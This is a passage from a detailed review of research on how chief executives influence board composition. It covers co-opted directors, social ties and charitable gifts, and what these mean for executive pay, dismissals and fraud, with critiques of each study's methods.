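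To estimate how much a connection to the board helps a candidate, Cai and colleagues compared each appointee with people who joined the boards of similar companies in the same metropolitan area at about the same time, and so were qualified and willing to serve. A connection raised a candidate's odds of appointment by 64%.

Recruiting through connections can make a board more diverse. A previous working relationship raised by 32% the odds that an all-male board would appoint a woman, and by 30% the odds that a board would appoint someone with a skill it lacked. Cai and colleagues suggest that directors are more willing to accept an unfamiliar kind of colleague if one of them can vouch for the candidate. Complex companies and companies in competitive industries had higher announcement returns when they appointed connected directors, and shareholders gave those directors more votes.

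Connections to the chief executive had the opposite effect. Directors with these connections had lower announcement returns and less support from shareholders, and companies with weak internal controls were more likely to appoint them. When a board wants someone it can trust, it seems to matter which member vouches for the candidate.

Ferri and colleagues also looked at share prices, using 1,799 announcements that didn't coincide with other company news. Prices did not respond measurably to the appointment of directors recommended by executives or by independent directors. They rose by about 0.19% for search firms' candidates, but the advantage over independent directors' candidates disappeared after accounting for differences between companies, except among first-time directors. Companies disclose who recommended a director only later, if at all, so investors were judging the director without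 that information. In the 1990s, investors could see from the make-up of the nominating committee whether the chief executive was involved, which may help explain why Shivdasani and Yermack found a penalty and this study did not.

### Votes against directors after they join

Outsiders can't normally see what an individual director does in the boardroom, so Ferri and colleagues used shareholder votes. New directors win their first election almost unanimously, partly because the firms that advise investors don't hold them responsible for decisions made before they arrived, so later elections are more revealing. Among executives' picks, 20% received more than 20% opposing votes at least once, compared with 14% of independent directors' picks and 8% of search firms' picks. Opposition of that size rarely unseats a director, but researchers treat it as a sign of serious discontent.

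The discontent could come from the type of person executives choose or from how directors behave once they owe an executive their seat. To separate the two, Ferri and colleagues looked at votes on the same directors at other boards where they had sat earlier, and found that the three groups had received almost equal levels of dissent. If executives were simply choosing people who habitually side with management, their picks should have drawn more opposition at the earlier companies too. Ferri and colleagues therefore suggest that the recommendation itself affects a director's behavior, consciously or not.

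This is the closest the disclosure records come to supporting the reciprocity theory, but the test excludes first-time directors, who make up almost half of executives' picks. It is also unknown who recommended the other directors for their earlier seats. If chief executives had recommended many directors in all three groups, the groups could have looked alike for that reason.

Votes are also only indirect evidence of what a director does. Shareholders usually see the decisions of a board or committee, and may vote against a director because of a pay package he or she opposed in private. After three years, executives' picks were more likely than the others to hold committee seats and leadership posts, which may expose them to more blame. Some shareholders may also have voted against directors because an executive had recommended them. The study covered only directors whose recommender the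 company had disclosed, so any investor who read the proxy statement knew who it was.

Companies where executives recommend directors may simply have unhappier shareholders. With controls for company characteristics, industry and year, search firms' candidates still drew less dissent than those recommended by executives or independent directors. In discussing that test, Ferri and colleagues don't report whether executives' picks still drew more dissent than independent directors' picks, the comparison that matters most for loyalty to the chief executive.

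### Gratitude and prior sympathy

Stock analysts' opinions of companies are on record, so researchers can study an analyst's attitude before he or she becomes a director. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012) examines analysts who later became independent directors. The appointed analysts were more optimistic when optimism benefited companies most. The companies that appointed them were more likely to have management on the nominating committee. After the appointments, these companies raised the chief executive's pay and managed their reported earnings more heavily.

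Here, the sympathy came before the board seat, so gratitude for the seat can't fully explain it. Some of the analysts may have hoped for a reward, but a chief executive looking for a friendly director could also pick someone who already admired the company. Former analysts are a small and unusual group of directors. Companies that appoint them seem to be badly governed in other ways, so the rise in pay may have had other causes.

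Kim and colleagues tested whether directors go easier on a chief executive out of gratitude after she helps them get a seat at another company. The study covers 2,144 directors who gained new seats at US companies between 2003 and 2012. The more contacts a chief executive had, the more likely her directors were to gain seats at companies where she had those contacts.

Kim and colleagues found little sign that the favor led to leniency. It was not associated with higher pay for the chief executive, or with pay or turnover that was less sensitive to performance. Shareholders of the original company did not seem to think its directors were compromised. Chief executives did appear to return favors, as they were much more likely to send directors to companies that had recently helped them fill a seat on their own boards.

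This result counts against a simple version of the reciprocity theory, in which any favor makes a director more lenient. But the directors already had seats on the chief executive's board, and an extra seat elsewhere may create a weaker sense of obligation than the first one did. Kim and colleagues also had to infer the favor, because they knew that a director had joined a company where the chief executive had contacts, but not whether the chief executive had recommended the director. If many of these directors were appointed without such a recommendation, the study would find little leniency even if real favors produced it.

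### Influence without a recommendation

A chief executive may shape a board without proposing anyone, by discouraging the appointment of directors she would find troublesome. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) looked for this on audit committees in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*. A member who has prepared or audited accounts is better able to question how management reports results, so a chief executive who wants more freedom over the accounts has reason to prefer someone else.

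The study used 21,039 yearly observations of US companies from 2006 to 2017, when the exchanges' new rules were already in force. It measured each chief executive's power by formal position, shareholding, expertise, prestige and social ties to members of the nominating committee. The average chance that a company appointed an accounting expert was 13%. Moving from a chief executive at the 25th percentile of power to one at the 75th lowered that chance by 23.08% in relative terms, to about 10%.

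At companies with powerful chief executives, accounting experts were also less likely to combine experience, high status and a lack of social ties to the chief executive, and experts who did were less likely to chair the audit committee. Where these companies had weaker experts, those that made more use of accounting discretion were more likely to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. Managers can produce such results by adjusting accounting estimates, although a company may also meet its forecasts honestly.

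Bedford and colleagues found none of the patterns one would expect if accounting experts simply preferred not to work with domineering chief executives. They found no evidence that experts made exceptions for prestigious companies or those at low risk of lawsuits, left powerful chief executives' boards more often, or demanded higher fees for joining. When they examined the components of power separately, the chief executive's social ties to the nominating committee were an important predictor of whether the audit committee had accounting experts.

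Bedford and colleagues infer that chief executives influence the committee informally. In support, they cite one study in which 73% of the directors interviewed said that chief executives influence the selection of audit committee members, and another in which 53% said that chief executives have significant influence over nominations generally. But their own data contain no record of a chief executive objecting to a candidate. A chief executive could also have become powerful through years of good results, in which case the bargaining theory would predict a less demanding board as part of her reward.

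### Rejected candidates, private suggestions and cause

Filings cover only the people who were appointed. If a chief executive turns down three demanding candidates and accepts a fourth suggested by an independent director, the appointment looks the same in the records as one in which she played no part. Ferri and colleagues note that candidates from different sources probably differ more among those rejected than among those appointed, because every appointee had to be acceptable to the same board. Comparing each appointee with people who joined similar boards, as Cai and colleagues did, gives a better idea of who was available, but not of whom the board considered.

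Records can also miss a chief executive's private suggestion to an independent director, who then passes the name to the nominating committee as his or her own idea. The rule requires the company to list both of them, but an outsider has little chance of finding out if it doesn't. Ferri and colleagues also point out that some independent directors who recommend candidates got their own seats on the chief executive's recommendation and may share her preferences. They propose that the SEC require an annual table giving the source for every director. Companies now have to give the source only in the first proxy statement after an appointment, so an investor who wants to know how a whole board was recruited has to search many years of filings.

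Companies choose the source of a recommendation as well as the director, so it is hard to establish what effect the source has. A board that trusts its chief executive for good reason may welcome her candidates and rarely need to confront her. Ferri and colleagues say their study can't show what difference the source makes. They also couldn't test whether boards with many executive-recommended directors are slower to dismiss a failing chief executive. The source was missing for about three-quarters of new directors, so they couldn't count the executive-recommended directors on each board.

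## Directors who joined after the chief executive took office

Companies seldom say who recommended a director, but they do disclose when each director joined. Coles and colleagues used those dates to measure how far a board depends on its chief executive. They reasoned that directors who join while she is in office, even those the stock exchanges would class as independent, are more likely to feel allegiance to her because she had a part in their appointment.

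### Two measures of a board

The first measure is co-option:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors.

The second is non-co-opted independence:

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who were on the board before she took office ÷ all directors.

Suppose a chief executive took office six years ago, when she already sat on the company's ten-person board. The board now looks like this:

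| | Joined after she took office | On the board before she took office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Not independent | 1 (the finance chief) | 2 (herself and a gray director) | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Seven of the ten directors are independent, so the board meets the exchanges' requirement for a majority of independent directors. But five of the ten joined after the chief executive took office, so co-option is 0.5. Only three of the independent directors joined before then, so non-co-opted independence is 0.3.

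Coles and colleagues also calculate a version of co-option that weights directors by their years of service, since newcomers may have less influence. If the five newer directors have served 3 years on average and the five longer-serving ones 9 years, weighted co-option is 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25.

The invented board is close to the average in the data, which cover about 18,000 company-years from 1996 to 2010 at US companies in Standard & Poor's indexes of large, medium and small companies. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% had joined after the chief executive took office (a co-option of 0.47), and independent directors who were there before the chief executive made up only about a third of the board. A board's formal independence was almost uncorrelated with its co-option (−0.07).

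The share of independent directors stayed near 69% however long the chief executive had served, even as newer independent directors gradually replaced older ones. Graham and colleagues found that independence barely falls during a chief executive's tenure, but they were not measuring this replacement.

### Dismissals

Coles and colleagues modeled the chance *p* that a company forces out its chief executive in a given year. Let *C* be co-option and *R* the company's share return over the past year minus the market's. Their main estimate, leaving out the control variables, is

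ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = constant − 2.153*R* + 2.021(*C* × *R*) + 3.817*C*.

In the equation for the log odds of dismissal, the coefficient on returns is −2.153 + 2.021*C*, where *C* is the share of directors who are co-opted. On a board with no co-opted directors, the coefficient is −2.15, so poor returns raise the odds of dismissal considerably. On a fully co-opted board it is −0.13, so returns have almost no effect on the odds.

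Coles and colleagues then convert these effects into changes in probability. The resulting figure is −1.331 at average co-option, −0.476 when co-option is one standard deviation higher, and −0.092 on a fully co-opted board. One standard deviation is about three more seats on a board of ten. At average co-option, if a company's shares trail the market by a further 10 percentage points, the chance of dismissal rises by about 13%. The same shortfall raises it by about 5% with three more co-opted directors, and by about 1% if the whole board is co-opted. (The notes to the paper's results describe these figures as responses to a 1% change in returns, but only the reading used here fits the coefficients.)

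The drop of almost two-thirds is from a small starting number. Companies forced out about 2.5% of their chief executives each year. A 10-point shortfall would raise that rate to about 2.8% on the average board, so even boards with typical co-option seldom dismiss a chief executive for one poor year.

The share of independent directors had no detectable effect on how strongly dismissals followed returns. This may help explain why earlier research on board independence produced mixed results, since a count of independent directors combines those who joined before the chief executive with those who joined after.

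### Pay and investment

A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was associated with about 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. Coles and colleagues found no sign that more co-opted boards also tied the chief executive's wealth more closely to the share price, which could have justified the extra pay as compensation for bearing more risk. If anything, the link was weaker on those boards, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. Having more independent directors was not associated with lower pay.

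Companies where more of the board was co-opted also spent more on buildings and equipment. Average spending was 5.2% of assets, and a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option raised it to about 5.4%. Coles and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra spending was against shareholders' interests. The result disappeared when they compared companies with others in the same industry instead of with themselves over time. Spending was slightly lower where more directors were independent. This was the only outcome on which ordinary independence had roughly the effect its advocates would expect.

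### Older and newer independent directors

Some co-opted directors are executives who work for the chief executive and are not expected to monitor their boss strictly. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting only co-opted directors who were formally independent. Dismissals again depended less on returns, pay was higher, and the chief executive's wealth depended less on the share price. Co-opted directors who were not independent had no measurable link with pay.

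By contrast, companies with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office paid the chief executive less and invested less, and their dismissals of chief executives followed returns more closely. Coles and colleagues conclude that these earlier directors are the effective monitors.

These two sets of results are largely the same evidence. The total share of independent directors hardly changes, so when a company gains a co-opted independent director, it usually loses one who joined before the chief executive took office. The figures therefore can't easily show whether the results come from newcomers being lenient or from longer-serving directors being strict. They also describe whole boards rather than individual directors.

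Most directors who were on the board before the chief executive took office helped hire her. If von Meyerinck and colleagues are right, they should be slow to dismiss her because they fear admitting a mistake. If they are still stricter than the directors who joined later, the later directors' reluctance to dismiss her must have a stronger cause than that fear.

### The 2002 rule changes

Coles and colleagues used the exchanges' majority-independence rule to test whether co-option causes these differences. Companies without an independent majority in 2001 had to recruit independent directors, who count as co-opted because they joined under the sitting chief executive. The rule thus raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the companies' results.

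The reforms of those years also changed much else, including who sat on pay and audit committees and who had to certify the accounts, which makes the effect of co-option hard to isolate. Coles and colleagues estimated the link between co-option and pay before and after the change, separately for companies that already complied in 2001 and for those that did not. They assumed that only the other reforms could change the link after 2002 at the companies that already complied. They subtracted the change at those companies from the link found after 2002 at the companies that had to recruit, and called the remainder the "clean" effect of co-option.

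| Outcome | Main estimate | Rule-change estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the link between returns and dismissal | 2.00 | 8.92 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Logarithm of pay | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Change in the chief executive's wealth when the share price rises 1% | −$285,000 (not significant) | +$836,000 (not significant) |
| Investment as a share of assets | 0.006 | 0.010 (not significant) |

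The results for dismissals and pay keep the same direction, which supports a causal effect, but the estimates are hard to believe because they are so large. A coefficient of 0.84 would mean that pay more than doubles when a board goes from no co-opted directors to all co-opted directors, and the estimate for dismissals is more than four times the original one.

The method also assumes that from 2002 to 2010, co-option at the companies that had to recruit was free of the usual biases. But over those nine years, their directors also joined and retired for ordinary reasons, and their chief executives succeeded or failed. The rule can explain why the first new directors joined much better than why particular directors sat on those boards in 2009.

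### Tenure

Co-option rises almost automatically with a chief executive's tenure. High co-option may therefore reflect her growing power, or a long record that gives the board good reason to excuse one bad year.

Coles and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the chief executive's tenure in several ways. They controlled for it in every analysis. They also replaced co-option with the part of it that tenure does not predict. For example, if boards typically reach a co-option of 0.5 by a chief executive's sixth year, a board at 0.7 in that year would score 0.2. This measure gave similar results. Finally, they dropped co-option and tested tenure alone. It had no link with pay or investment, so it is a poor explanation of those two findings.

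The chief executive's tenure remains a possible explanation of the finding on dismissals. Tenure alone weakened the link between returns and dismissals much as co-option did. The main analysis controls for tenure's effect on the overall chance of dismissal, but it doesn't allow tenure to change how strongly boards react to returns. When Coles and colleagues used the part of co-option that tenure does not predict, and also let other features of the board affect its reaction to returns, the result was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.195).

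They also considered whether new directors are simply inexperienced and slow to act. Directors' average years of service did not account for the results.

### Departures before 60

The rule that counts departures before age 60 as forced is a bigger weakness. It counts a chief executive who leaves at 55 to run a larger company as dismissed, but not one whom the board removes at 61. The resulting rate of 2.5% a year lies between the 1.9% and 3.0% found in two other studies, but the rule could get the overall rate right and still misclassify individual departures.

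These errors could produce the main result even if co-opted boards dismiss failing chief executives as readily as other boards do. A chief executive who has served long enough to have a heavily co-opted board may be ready to leave by choice in her late fifties, and such departures have little to do with poor returns. If they are more common under co-opted boards, the supposed dismissals there will seem to follow returns less closely.

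The coefficient of 3.817 on co-option is another reason for caution. Coles and colleagues expected a chief executive with a more co-opted board to be less likely to lose her job at a given level of performance. In their equation, however, raising co-option changes the log odds of departure by 3.817 + 2.021*R*, where *R* is the stock's return minus the market's. The effect is 3.817 when the shares match the market and still about 1.8 when they trail it by 100 percentage points. The estimates imply that chief executives with more co-opted boards are more likely to leave before 60 at any realistic level of performance.

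A likely reason is that co-option rises throughout a chief executive's tenure and falls when a successor takes over, because everyone then on the board was there before the successor. Since the analysis compares each company with itself, chief executives' departures tend to coincide with high co-option. This need not mean that co-opted boards are strict. The finding that departures depend less on returns at companies with these boards is also narrower than the claim that co-opted directors protect the chief executive's job.

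### Directors the chief executive did not pick

Co-option counts every director who joined during a chief executive's tenure, including those she had no part in choosing. Ferri and colleagues found that executives had recommended only about a fifth of the new independent directors for whom companies disclosed a source. Even if the true share is higher, co-option includes many directors whom a search firm or another director proposed. The measure also leaves out anyone whom the future chief executive helped recruit while she was still a senior manager.

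If using arrival dates to identify handpicked directors caused only random error, it would probably make the measured effect of these directors too small. But arrival dates may capture something other than the chief executive's choice, because everyone who joined after her has known the company only under her leadership, whoever proposed them, and may regard her strategy as normal.

Coles and colleagues checked their results on co-option against Shivdasani and Yermack's measure of the chief executive's involvement in choosing directors, which is based on the nominating committee. By that measure, chief executives were involved at about 54% of companies in 1998 and 1.9% in 2010. Controlling for involvement did not change the results on co-option. Involvement itself was not linked to pay or to how closely dismissals followed returns, but it was linked to higher investment. This counts somewhat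 against the idea that the chief executive's choice of directors is what matters, since sitting on the committee is a more direct form of influence than being in office when a director joins.

Directors who joined before the chief executive took office are also a selected group. *The Role of Networks in the CEO and Director Labor Market* (Liu, 2010) found that new chief executives reshape their boards early in their tenure. Outside directors who were close to the chief executive in age and had worked at the same places were less likely to lose their seats. When directors without such connections left, the company tended to appoint people who had them. Some non-co-opted directors may therefore have kept their seats because they got along with the new chief executive, and some co-opted directors may be lenient because of an earlier connection.

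### Appointments and fraud

Directors can be tied to a chief executive by appointment, earlier acquaintance, or both. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured these ties separately. Companies were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught when the chief executive had appointed more of their top executives and directors. Ties through past employment, education or social organizations had no significant effect.

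Fraud is difficult to study because researchers see only the detected cases. If a chief executive's appointees both make fraud easier and help hide it, the number of known cases might not rise. Khanna and colleagues therefore distinguish between committing fraud and being detected. They argue that appointees also make fraud easier to coordinate and make the chief executive less likely to lose her job if it comes out.

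These results fit the reciprocity theory better than the similarity theory. If directors were lenient mainly because they resembled the chief executive, a shared school or club should have mattered too. But a chief executive who intends to break the rules may appoint people who were already willing to go along, in which case the appointment is not what made them lenient. Ties made by appointment also accumulate with tenure, so this measure has the same problem as co-option.

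Part of the effect comes from managers, not the board. CPA Practice Advisor (2013) reported on an earlier version of the study, which covered public companies from 1996 to 2006. After a fraud was discovered, a chief executive who had appointed all four of the other top executives was 30% less likely to lose her job than one who had appointed none. Those executives work for her every day and depend on her for their careers, so their loyalty is weak evidence about outside directors.

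Not all researchers find that other ties are harmless. In *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud*, Kedia and Prabhala (2010) studied SEC enforcement actions from 2000 to 2006 and found that fraud was significantly related to chief executives' connections with their boards. The nature of this relation depended on the type of institution where the connection began. If some connections raise the risk of fraud and others lower it, an analysis that combines them might show no effect.

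### Accounts, pay recovery and fines

In *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018) measured the share of audit committee members who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Companies with a higher share were more likely to misstate their accounts and made more use of accounting estimates that managers can adjust. The association was weaker when the committee's chair was an accounting expert, so expertise may partly make up for a lack of independence from the chief executive.

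A board's willingness to take back executives' pay is a more direct test of loyalty. Many companies have adopted clawbacks, policies that let them recover pay from executives after correcting false accounts. *Not Clawing the Hand that Feeds You* (Huang, Lim and Ng, 2019) covers 2,900 company-years between 2007 and 2013. The more co-opted a board was, the less likely it was to have a clawback in a given year. Every company in the sample adopted one at some point in that period, so the result concerns delay rather than outright refusal.

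The details are consistent with directors wanting to protect the chief executive. The association was stronger if at least one co-opted director sat on the pay committee, and if the company had corrected its accounts before, which made the policy more likely to apply. But clawbacks rarely cost executives anything. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 242 companies that corrected their accounts after adopting a clawback, only three of which recovered any pay. Directors who delayed such a policy were therefore protecting the chief executive from a small risk, and may also have been avoiding an unpleasant conversation.

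In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021) compared board co-option with the penalties that federal agencies imposed on 696 US companies from 2001 to 2015 for offenses such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and price-fixing. Companies with more co-opted boards paid larger penalties. The relation was stronger where co-opted directors attended fewer meetings and proposed fewer agenda items, which suggests that inattention, as well as loyalty to the chief executive, helps explain it.

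Zaman and colleagues report that one standard deviation more co-option goes with a 4.3% rise in misconduct, which they convert into $323,000 in fines. The conversion is mistaken because they divide the rise in the logarithm of fines, 0.262, by the average logarithm and then apply the result to dollars. A rise of 0.262 in the logarithm would normally mean about 30% more in dollars, but that figure is also unreliable because companies paid no fines in at least a quarter of the years. The number of penalties, which is easier to interpret, rose by only about 2% by the same logarithmic method.

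The main analysis in that study compares different companies within an industry and doesn't control for the chief executive's tenure. To better test for causation, Zaman and colleagues also studied companies whose chief executives died suddenly, and they report results consistent with their main finding. Only 17 of the 42 deaths were followed by a fall in co-option, so the test depends on very few companies. A death also brings in a new chief executive, who may run the company differently regardless of what the directors do.

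They found that the relation was strongest at companies with less powerful chief executives, which is also unexpected if co-option works through the chief executive's power. This may be because a dominant chief executive gets her way with any board, so the board's make-up matters only under a weaker one.

Large samples can also produce statistically significant results of little practical importance. Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, examined 9,620 annual reports from 1996 to 2018 and found that companies with more co-opted boards wrote less readable ones. Readability fell by 0.023 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in co-option, which is too small a difference for readers to notice.

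### Takeover defenses and conflicting results

A chief executive usually loses her job after a hostile takeover, so she has reason to want defenses against one, such as rules that make it hard for a buyer to replace the board. Mohammad Dulal Miah, Rashedul Hasan and Sabur Mollah studied 5,585 company-years from 2012 to 2022 and found that companies with more co-opted boards had more of these defenses. The relation was stronger where executives' pay was above the industry average, according to *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

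The researchers give two figures for the size of the effect that are hard to reconcile. Companies with co-opted boards had 0.8% more defenses than other companies, which implies a negligible effect. Yet a 1% increase in the share of co-opted directors was associated with a 1.4% increase in the index of defenses, which would be a very large effect.

An earlier study by S. M. Lee and colleagues (2021) found the opposite, that companies with more co-opted boards adopted fewer takeover defenses. They suggest that a friendly board and a defense are substitutes, so a chief executive whose directors already protect her has less need of legal barriers. The idea that co-opted directors serve the chief executive could explain either result, so studies of takeover defenses can't do much to test it unless researchers commit to one prediction in advance.

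Other findings also conflict. Chintrakarn and colleagues (2016) found that companies with more co-opted boards spent more on research and development, and attributed this to chief executives feeling secure enough to invest for the long term. Harris and colleagues (2019) judged much of this spending inefficient. Another study found that companies with more co-opted boards were less risky during the 2008 financial crisis, but several others found them riskier in general.

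Coles and colleagues suspected that co-option also has benefits. A chief executive who feels safe may put more effort into learning things useful only at her company, or back risky projects that take years to pay off. In preliminary work, they found more co-option at companies where such knowledge seemed important, such as those that spend heavily on research. At these companies, market value relative to assets rose with co-option. They held back the detailed results until they had a firmer basis for the analysis. The friendly-board theory predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because successful chief executives stay long enough to fill their boards.

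Lenders seem to take the less favorable view. Lim and colleagues (2020), whose work Zaman and colleagues summarize, found that loans to companies whose boards were more co-opted placed more restrictions on the borrower. Lenders' caution is informative because they lose money if they misjudge a borrower, but they may be reacting to other features of these companies.

Most published studies of co-option report harm to shareholders or others, and a minority report benefits. When researchers include co-option in an analysis, the usual measure of independence often loses its explanatory power, as it did for Coles and colleagues. Only a little over half of the studies try to address endogeneity, and few studies examine the advice that directors give. About seven in ten use US companies. Yang and colleagues instead studied Australian pension funds in 2023, and found that only independent directors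 who joined before the chief executive took office were associated with better returns and lower fees for members.

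## Directors with social or professional ties to the chief executive

Co-option depends on when a director joined the board, not on how well the director knows the chief executive. Other researchers have looked for social ties, which are links outside the company such as a shared school, past employer, club or charity. The exchanges' checklists cover almost none of these ties.

### Shared backgrounds at the largest US companies

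Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, calculated how many boards would lose their independent majority if social ties disqualified a director. The version of the study in Seoyoung Kim's dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (2009), covers 704 company-years at the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. Hwang and Kim looked for six kinds of tie to the chief executive and called a director with at least two of them socially dependent.

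| Tie | What counts | Share of socially dependent directors who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Born in the same region of the US, or in the same foreign country | 68.0% |
| Third party | Another director has at least two direct ties to each of them | 66.0% |
| Industry | Same industry of main employment, out of 49 | 65.2% |
| Academic subject | Same subject group, out of 26 | 60.2% |
| University | Same university, and born no more than three years apart | 49.6% |
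| Military service | Both served | 8.9% |

By the usual standard, 87.4% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62.4% did when directors also had to be socially independent. On average, 29.6% of directors had a conventional tie, and 41.6% had a conventional or social tie. The social criteria therefore disqualified about another 12% of directors, or one or two seats on a board of twelve. This was enough to remove the independent majority from many boards, evidently because their majorities were narrow.

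The usual standard of independence can miss a director's social ties to the chief executive. At the drug distributor Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the thirteen directors were conventionally independent, but only five of those ten were also socially independent. One of the other five came from the chief executive's hometown, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm.

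Having a majority of conventionally independent directors made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. When most directors were both conventionally and socially independent, the chief executive received about $3.3 million a year less; average pay was $12.8 million. Among companies with a conventionally independent majority, those without a majority that was also socially independent paid their chief executives $4.1 million more.

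Pay also followed results less closely at those companies. When shareholders lost 20%, the chief executive's pay fell by about 18% under a board that was independent in both senses and about 8% under one that was only conventionally independent. The difference is significant only at the 10% level.

The evidence on dismissals is weaker. According to the published abstract, chief executive turnover was more sensitive to performance under socially independent boards. In the dissertation, a fall in returns of one standard deviation raised the probability of a departure by about 3.2% less when the board was only conventionally independent, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). Departures were also 3.7% less likely overall at companies with only conventionally independent boards (*p* = 0.09). The analysis counts every departure and adjusts only for the chief executive's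 age and tenure, so it can't cleanly separate dismissals from retirements.

Hwang and Kim found that the more of a chief executive's pay they could attribute to the board's social ties, the worse the company did over the next three years. The effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in that part of pay was followed by a return on assets about 0.4 percentage points lower in the first year. Higher pay under a friendly board could reflect a difficult job rather than weak oversight, since a chief executive with such a job may need both more money and directors who will advise her. Hwang and Kim reasoned that extra pay of that kind should not be followed by worse results. They compared different companies because boards changed too little to compare each company with itself, so lasting differences between companies may still explain part of the result.

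Hwang and Kim's measure of social ties reflects similarity more than friendship. A director and a chief executive who were both born in the South and both studied engineering count as tied even if they had never met before the director joined the board. The pay results therefore fit an explanation based on similarity at least as well as one based on favors. Hwang and Kim lacked birthplaces for a third of the people and academic subjects for about two-fifths, and they counted missing information as no tie, which probably makes the measured differences too small.

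The dissertation also reports that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for audit committees, 11% of the companies whose committees lost members with conventional ties replaced them with directors who had social ties to the chief executive. No rule prevented this. Those companies then managed their reported earnings more heavily than the others.

### French elite networks

Networks are easier to identify in France than in the US because a small number of selective colleges, the grandes écoles, educate much of the French business elite. For *Does the Rolodex Matter?* (2012), Bang Dang Nguyen used a directory of French executives to code who had studied and worked with whom at the largest listed companies. His data contain 2,536 half-yearly observations between 1994 and 2001.

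Chief executives who belonged to the same networks as several of their directors were "almost three times less likely to be fired" than unconnected ones with the same poor performance, Nguyen told Cambridge Judge Business School in *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2012). For example, if an unconnected chief executive had a 6% chance of dismissal, a connected one would have a little over 2%.

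Connected directors may be patient because they know that the chief executive is able, or that the poor results were not her fault. Nguyen controlled for both ability and the directors' better information, and the link remained. But ability is hard to measure, and another of his findings could reflect it. Only 62% of dismissed chief executives found new jobs, and those with connections were more likely to find one, and to find a better one. Nguyen attributes this to the network too, but the new employers may have correctly judged these people to be able.

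*Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, IEDP's summary of the study for managers, gives Nguyen's explanation that members of a network go easy on one another because they fear reprisals or damage to their own and the network's reputation. This motive differs from gratitude, since a director could stay in good standing with the rest of the network by protecting a chief executive who had done nothing for him.

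In *Social networks in the boardroom*, Kramarz and Thesmar studied listed French companies and found that chief executives' networks closely resembled their directors'. Networks of former senior civil servants had the most influence on who joined boards. Companies where these networks were most active paid their chief executives more and replaced them less often.

### Friends of friends

Shareholders can fairly easily discover direct ties between a director and the chief executive, such as having worked together, but are much less likely to notice indirect ties, such as a close friend in common. *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover* (Balsam, Kwack and Lee, 2017) examined the two kinds of tie separately. Indirect ties between chief executives and independent directors were associated with higher chief executive pay, but direct ties were not. Both were associated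 with fewer forced departures of chief executives.

Balsam and colleagues suggest that directors with visible ties to the chief executive are wary of provoking outrage. Shareholders and the press watch executive pay closely, so a known friend who approved a large package would invite accusations of favoritism. They suggest that dismissal decisions attract less scrutiny, so even these directors feel free to protect the chief executive's job.

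A director who is a friend of the chief executive may be able to do her a larger favor, at less risk, by keeping quiet about her poor performance than by approving excessive pay. A US company publishes its chief executive's pay every year, and anyone can compare it with what rivals pay. But when a board keeps a chief executive it ought to replace, it has nothing to announce, and outsiders can't tell whether the directors discussed replacing her.

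Balsam and colleagues conjecture that fear of outrage explains the pattern, but other explanations are possible. A chief executive who has many indirect ties to her own directors probably has many contacts elsewhere too, so she may get more job offers and be able to ask for more money even if the board isn't lenient. Direct friendships with directors may also make the job so safe that she will accept less pay, but this doesn't easily explain why indirect ties went with both safer jobs and higher pay.

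The outrage theory could be tested at companies that few analysts or journalists follow. Directors who are direct friends of the chief executive should have less outrage to fear there, so the chief executive's pay should be higher when they are on the board, as it is when directors have indirect ties. If it isn't, something other than fear of outrage is holding pay down.

Hwang and Kim found higher pay where directors shared traits directly with the chief executive, which appears to conflict with this study. But most of the ties they counted were probably hard to see, because few shareholders would notice a common birthplace or academic subject, and two-thirds of the directors they classed as socially dependent also had a third-party link. If Balsam and colleagues are right, making companies disclose directors' friendships would restrain pay but do little to make boards more willing to dismiss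 a chief executive.

### Gifts to directors' charities

A tie can also form after a director joins the board. Many outside directors help run charities and have to raise money for them, and a company can make that easier by donating. Under the NYSE's rules, such gifts do not disqualify a director from being considered independent, whatever their size. The company has to disclose them only if the director is an executive officer of the charity and the gifts exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue.

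Cai, Xu and Yang (2016), in *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence*, matched donation records with charities affiliated with independent directors at 400 large US companies from 2003 to 2012. In about a quarter of company-years, the company gave to at least one such charity. These gifts totalled $1.5 million a year on average, or about $500,000 for each director concerned, compared with average director pay of $200,000. In 2008, the energy company Exelon gave to seven charities affiliated with the chair of its pay committee and five affiliated with its lead independent director. Exelon described all the payments as immaterial under the independence criteria.

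After adjustment for size, performance and other influences on pay, companies that made these gifts paid their chief executives 9.2% more than other companies did, a difference of about $874,000 a year. In the published version, *Paying by Donating* (2021), the figure is 9.4%. In the draft, the difference was 15.3% when the money went to a charity of the pay committee's chair. Gifts to charities of independent directors outside that committee had no significant link with pay, and neither did gifts to charities unconnected with any independent director. If companies' wealth and generosity explained the higher pay, these other gifts would probably have been linked with it too.

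Some of the further tests are stronger than any in the other studies of ties. The researchers looked at directors who sat on two large boards in the same year, where only one of the companies gave to the director's charities. The chief executive's pay was higher at the company that gave, so the director's general leniency can't explain the difference. They also followed companies over time and found that when a company began such gifts, the chief executive's raise was $1.2 million larger than in other years, and when it stopped them all, the raise was $1.2 million smaller. Companies were more likely to start giving to a director's charities in the year after the director joined, and to stop in the year after the director retired.

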